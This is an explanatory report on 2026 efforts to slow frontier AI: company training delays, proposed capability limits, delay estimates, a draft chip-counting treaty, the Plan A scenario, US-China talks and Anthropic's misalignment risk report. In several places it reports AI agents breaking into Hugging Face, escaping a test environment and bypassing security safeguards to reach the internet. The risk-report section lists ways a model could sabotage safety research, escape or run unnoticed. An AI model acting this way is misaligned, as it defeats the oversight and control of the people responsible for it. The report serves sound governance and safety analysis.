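The White House Accord lets AI companies go as fast as they like. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking them to pause. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

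No major AI company announced a pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Because large models take a long time to build, nobody released a clearly better model than GPT-4 during those six months, and someone who looked only at releases could have concluded that the pause was working. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company that announces a delay has slowed down, because they can't see what it would have done otherwise.

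Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about rules and inspection, which people could have started to work out without a dangerous model to study, and which were still missing three years later.

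### From a staff petition to a training delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that slowing down would be an option. Their stated reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The companies believed they could be close to automating that research, and progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand the results.

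OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both also paused some training that summer, OpenAI for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic for several weeks on unreleased models after incidents of its own. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives both companies' announcements. These pauses all followed accidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

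On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

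Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues. The rest of the industry did not obviously follow, and a day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

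### Amodei on slowing down, in January, September and November

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down, though less than the titles of his essays suggest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. As in 2025, he allowed one exception. Democracies could slow down if denying those countries chips gave them a lead, which he now thought could last a few years.

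By September, Amodei was writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Limits on speed would have to wait for coordination among companies, and then among countries.

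In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry must slow down. He asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and pace frontier development. This time Anthropic also accepted some delay of its own before any such law existed.

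His view on stopping has hardly changed since January, but his view on slowing has reversed, given that most people would call a year or two "substantial". His two reasons explain why slowing became more necessary, but not why it became more feasible. The July statement may have helped, because he learned from it that his main rivals' chief scientists wanted the option too.

He considers it "infeasible" to get everyone to stop, but he thinks one company can. In the same passage he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

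### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with companies demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

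Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right if each company decides for itself when to raise a limit, but too harsh if someone independent decides, because a company that has to wait for permission has slowed down.

A limit on how smart AI can get needs a measure of smartness. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI only looks as if engineers had built it like earlier software, with a separate technique for each ability. Most of its intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, so he wants to measure how well a model does that. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

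perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. Companies could agree not to go below 6 until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood.

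Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures in return and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he has three objections to using this particular measure as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), sets out the objections with his numbers.

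His most damaging objection is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same result in pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a scale that combines many abilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

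Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the figure looked worse while the model stayed just as good. For example, a model that spread its guesses more evenly would have a higher perplexity but could still rank the possible tokens in the same order. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's related worry that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

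Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a way to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying text prediction was equally good, newer ones still improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a range from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity limit. It would probably take less, because companies would move their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover. Still, this result is more favorable to Pachocki's proposal than Kaplan's examples suggest, because a limit that misses half of all progress can still slow the frontier considerably.

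Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure, but he also wants companies to track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Why few companies slow down alone

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A table of made-up payoffs shows why. Two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or race, and a higher number for a company is better for that company.

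| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A is better off racing either way, and so is B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. An agreement to slow down is unstable here because each company would gain by breaking it while the other kept to it.

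Winning is worth 4 only if it is safe. Suppose instead that a company racing ahead alone might cause a catastrophe in which it gets nothing, and that the danger is negligible if both companies slow down. If the risk of catastrophe is c, winning is worth 4 × (1 − c), which is less than the 3 it gets if both slow down once c is more than 25%. A company that believes the risk is that high prefers joint restraint to winning, so it has no reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

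People who disagree about the danger therefore see different incentives to keep such an agreement. Jensen Huang, who puts the risk at 0%, would see no reason to keep it if he could break it unnoticed, while someone who thinks racing has a 50% chance of ending in disaster would gladly keep it.

Even a company that prefers joint restraint will race if it expects its rival to. In a simple example with two companies, A and B, both slowing down is worth 3 to A, winning because only B slows is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and slowing alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that B slows down, slowing is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is the better choice only if p is more than one half. Joint restraint is harder with more companies. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to keep an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all four keep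 it is only 66%.

Outside verification helps in both situations. If the companies would rather slow down together, it gives each evidence that the others are slowing down, which raises p. If they would rather win, it takes away the benefit of cheating. Suppose an inspector catches a cheat with probability q, and the other company then races too, so that both end up with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than 3 if q is more than one third. An inspector who misses half the cheating could be good enough, provided the other company can catch up quickly once it learns of the cheating.

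*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check a waiting period. The developer would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The fingerprint would show when the developer registered a model and whether it later swapped the weights. It wouldn't reveal a model that the developer never registered, so the auditor would also need to see which models the staff were using. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to do this kind of checking.

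Companies may also need the government's help because competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging without government support.

Anthropic's own choices fit the table quite well. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, at least initially, but the company adopted a 14-day period when acting alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

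Amodei's answer to the table is what he calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, a company can make restraint more attractive to its rivals by going first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this works to some extent, but points out that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which makes others race faster.

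### How many days the delays buy

Within a day, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) followed, using the project's latest model to calculate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

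| Measure | Estimate by | What is delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
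| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. The training delay and the waiting period are separate measures, so the 2 to 3 days is not an estimate of the effect of everything Anthropic announced.

Delaying a training run by six weeks slows AI progress by only a few days, because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can keep looking for better methods in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. Lifland thinks the model that produced this figure slightly underestimates the slowdown.

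Research also continues during a waiting period, with the best model that has already finished its wait. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait costs it only 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would cost 7 days. In general, for a wait of w days and a model that makes research s times as fast:

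days lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

The company loses some time with every new model. Over a long series of small improvements, the total comes to roughly w times the natural logarithm of the overall speed-up. If research ends up ten times as fast as it was at the start, that is:

- 14-day wait: 14 × 2.3 ≈ 32 days
- 60-day wait: 60 × 2.3 ≈ 138 days

These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126 days, though their model is far more detailed. A waiting period causes the longest delay when self-improvement is fastest. If AI only ever made research three times as fast, a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about 15 days, and a 60-day wait about 66. This pattern suits the purpose of the waiting period, which Amodei describes as a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

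These figures all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm one another. If that modelling exaggerates how fast AI can improve itself, every row is wrong in the same direction. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement to a model, which he considered generous. Anthropic's promise is an experiment that binds only Anthropic and covers models that "advance the frontier". If a rival that doesn't wait takes the lead, the field will lose less time than the table shows.

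Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's aim of gaining an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. If each additional day of waiting still gained about 2.1 days, gaining a full year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because the delay may take away a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI but hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

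Counting the days of delay also leaves out what the company does with them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three things that make advanced AI safer, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Anthropic says that the delay let it put more people on security and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes would be worth having even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous AI at all. Moving more than 100 people to safety work could also slow Anthropic down, but the estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the late start to training.

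### What the critics want instead

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks all of this is hopelessly inadequate. When Amodei's September essay came out, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said the proposal was like slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to escape human control, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would delay this by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. His estimate is more generous than Gould and Bostock's because he assumes that no research happens during the waits.

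He proposes that Anthropic stop, whatever its competitors do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. The payoff table gives 0 to a company that slows down alone, which seems to count against his proposal, but that score is based on the assumption that losing the race is worse than a race in which everyone takes part. If both end in catastrophe, a company loses nothing by stopping and may shock other people into acting. The proposal's weakness is that one company's departure might cause very little delay if rivals are only a few months behind.

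The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, but as a step towards an international agreement. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so countries would have to agree on it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland does not believe the problem is that close to a solution, though neither has much evidence because nobody has done it before.

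Another objection is that the wrong people are making these decisions. Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and will judge in January whether it has made enough progress. OpenAI proposed both the limits and the way to measure them. Both companies profit from going faster, and the billions of people who share the risk have no vote. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block training runs and releases, but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Amodei also wants the government to have this power, under the kind of defined procedure Anthropic asked for in June, when the government suspended Fable 5.

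Other people object that slowing down costs too much. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, a delay of 126 days would cost about two million lives:

60 million × 0.1 × 126 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.1 million

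That is a terrible loss of life, but it is about 0.026% of the eight billion people alive, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Whether people find that easy to believe depends on whether they think the danger is real or science fiction. The delay reduces the danger only if someone uses the time well.

The financial version of the objection is that a pause would end the investment that pays for AI, including safety research. Investors put in their money because they expect better models, but a short delay doesn't seem to frighten them. Anthropic first sold shares to the public earlier in November, at $83. On the morning it announced its delays, the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors who accepted a delay of six weeks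 might react very differently to the years that Lifland wants.

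## A draft treaty that would limit AI by counting chips

The years of slowdown that Lifland wants would need an agreement between countries, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already drafted one, article by article. The institute is a Californian nonprofit best known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier proposed a worldwide moratorium. No government has adopted either text, but the 2025 draft is specific enough for anyone to test its numbers.

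### Who joins, and what they could still train

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Under the council, a technical body would coordinate inspections, keep a register of chips and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. It already declares itself bound by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

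The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site. The developer has to show them its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The upper limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of both DeepSeek V3 and the made-up model Ledger, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's threshold is ten times higher, and crossing it only adds duties. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and because better methods get more out of each FLOP every year. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

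People could keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 that exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw those whose weights have been published. The draft therefore bans further training of old models if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Training away a model's refusals takes far less compute, so the draft would do little to stop people from misusing existing open-weight models.

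### From FLOP to chips and days

Inspectors would count chips because they can't see the computations the chips run. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place, or on one fast network, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The drafters assume that each chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and that half of this is useful work. For 16 chips:

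- speed: 16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- time to 10^22 FLOP: about 630,000 seconds, or a week
- time to 10^24 FLOP: about 63 million seconds, or two years

The largest undeclared cluster could therefore do a week's training before it needed approval, and would take two years to break the ban. Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering | Visible to satellites |
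|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Partly |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 | No |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never | No |

For most sizes, inspectors would find a cluster at about the time it could finish an illegal run. The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters, because its articles require a complete register within 120 days but the timetable in its appendix allows two years.

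The rule also affects people who never train a model, because it counts memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1,400, so a company that wanted to run the full model on its own chips would generally have to put those chips in a declared site.

### How inspectors would look for cheating

Inspections would start at the factories. Because few companies make advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print chips, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

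This would account for new chips but not the millions already in use. To find those, governments would go through several years of sales records from Nvidia, Huawei and the companies that build servers. Sales records don't show where smuggled chips ended up, and Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

Each country would then register its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely. A government could cheat by leaving a site off its list, so its rivals would want their own evidence.

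Satellites can help find hidden clusters of chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 15 megawatts, which requires conspicuous electrical equipment and produces heat that a thermal camera can detect. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough power to disguise a data centre. Satellites are less helpful for finding a cluster of a thousand H100s, which needs only about 1.5 megawatts, like many ordinary factories, but could complete an illegal training run in 12 days.

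At a declared site, inspectors would have to tell training from inference, which is running a trained model. Chips exchange far more data during training, so slow cables between groups of chips would prevent the training of a large model but still allow inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices inside the chips to take another two to five years to develop.

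These checks would not catch a permitted model doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so controlling training was enough. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The draft says that models capable of speeding up this research would require much more intrusive controls on inference, so it already needs revising on this point.

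A member with evidence of a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

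Insiders might reveal more, because a secret data centre needs electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might be frightened by what they were helping to build. The draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, forbids retaliation against them or their families, and requires members to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues consider insiders very useful for finding clusters of every size above the limit. However, asylum is little help to someone who can't leave the country, and a government can pick people unlikely to talk.

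Someone could also try to evade the rules by dividing chips among many buildings. A hundred sets of 16 chips, each in a different building, could finish an illegal training run in about a week if software could combine them over ordinary internet connections without losing speed. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid the rules, as well as research into software that would make this practical.

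### The ban on research

Algorithmic progress would weaken any fixed limit on chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then work that takes 16 chips today will take one chip after:

log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

Inspectors would eventually have to check home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They would instead ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips and ways to make them. No one could fund, teach or publish this research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would remain legal.

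This kind of research is hard to police because much of it needs little hardware, so inspectors would have to keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials would interview them, follow their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

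The ban could still slow research considerably without stopping it, because most researchers want legal, paid work and learn from each other's publications. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs, a secret group with few chips would also gain less from its discoveries.

Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy laws on atomic weapons and the old controls on encryption as precedents. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a rule, and the encryption controls didn't last.

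### Plan A: slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The plan also relies on counting chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that both countries would control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and let each other's auditors into the data centres.

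The main difference is that Plan A lets AI keep advancing. In the scenario, companies build more capable models at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs work on safety inside sealed data centres, and superintelligence follows around 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains why he prefers this to a halt in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He doubts that a halt would last, and expects a race at full speed once it broke down. He also worries that secret projects could catch up if everyone else stood still. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the project gave about a 50% chance that Plan A's own deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach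 expert-level AI undetected by then.

The second figure depends on how many chips a government could hide. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate equals 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. Even a tenth of that could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two hours, if China could use the chips together. No plausible inspection system could guarantee that a determined great power would stay under such a low limit. The more realistic aim is to keep any secret project far behind publicly known AI.

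The two plans recommend opposite policies on research. Scher and colleagues want dangerous methods to stay undiscovered, while Plan A would have companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot unsafe practices and check whether an AI had been given a hidden political agenda. Companies would still keep the weights secret, because *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that a leak would greatly speed up secret projects. Published methods would help those projects too, so Plan A tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, which are harder to copy.

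Those additional chips create another danger, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the deal collapsed after years of building, companies could race with far more compute than they would have had at the start. Under Plan A, the new chips would be easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each country's troops could reach the other's data centres without starting a world war. Kokotajlo also calls it "very reasonable" to restrict new data centres and allow better methods instead.

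The deepest disagreement is over whether people can safely use expert-level AIs to solve the safety problem. Kokotajlo thinks they probably can if they have years and guard the AIs well. Scher and colleagues call such a plan an irresponsible gamble, because early AIs might be unable to do the work or might have goals that conflict with it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their caution, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them. Plan A reasonably doubts that governments would maintain a halt for decades, but it has less evidence that its own sealed data centres would contain the AIs.

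### Objections to the draft

Under the draft treaty, violators would usually first face sanctions, visa bans or the loss of their chips. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the offending project, seize its hardware or bomb it, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Others could still attack it if it pursued superintelligence.

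Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, and that stating the consequences clearly makes violations less likely. They cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft says members will not treat a justified attack as a provocation, but it is hard to believe that Washington or Beijing would keep that promise after losing a data centre.

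Critics also fear that the agreement would give two governments too much power, including the means to monitor researchers and a veto over everyone else's large models. The drafters accept that governments could abuse this power, but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring for years to prevent something nobody was about to build.

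Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would also delay or prevent some of AI's benefits, but point out that existing models and specialised research could continue. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, as in the earlier estimate for a waiting period, a ten-year halt would lead to about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to 0.75% of the people now alive. The halt would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A halt that worked would be worthwhile for someone who accepts the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues argue from, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject it.

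The drafters conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Some critics Mowshowitz discusses doubt that any deal would suit both sides, because China would refuse to stay permanently behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead. He thinks a deal would be difficult but notes that peace treaties often look impossible until someone signs them.

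### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials had met in New York beforehand to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which schedule the next round of talks for November.

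Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. The presidents also don't seem equally worried about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

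An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't limit what anyone trains or let either country count the other's chips. Scher and colleagues set out six stages towards safe superintelligence. The second includes secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over limits come in the third, and the full agreement in the fourth.

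Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Governments could also develop the monitoring equipment before they agree on how to use it, and the Institute for Progress recommends an American consortium to build and test it.

The Cold War gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. They didn't sign their first treaty limiting missiles until 1972.

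## How confidence in control enters risk estimates: Anthropic's 2026 risk report

Years of negotiation over limits on AI make sense only if AI would be dangerous without them. Any estimate of that danger includes a guess, often unstated, about how well people can control AI. Someone who trusts a company's safeguards will report a lower risk than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

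Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts on aims that its makers did not intend and would object to. The report focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used both models heavily, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

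### The argument for "low"

Anthropic describes eight ways a model with access to an important organisation's systems could deliberately do lasting damage. The model could put too little effort into safety research or sabotage it, or hide flaws in code or training data to benefit later models. It could also escape to outside computers, keep running unnoticed inside the company, or undermine decisions at other AI companies or in governments.

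*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction on the forum LessWrong, lays out the arithmetic. Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents

- Some misalignment certainly exists, because Anthropic has seen models misbehave in order to finish difficult tasks. The company expects little catastrophic harm from this and thinks it would prevent most of it.
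- Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment across a wide range of situations without anyone having found it. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent the harm.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is easier to miss. Anthropic still rates the expected harm as low, but with less confidence.

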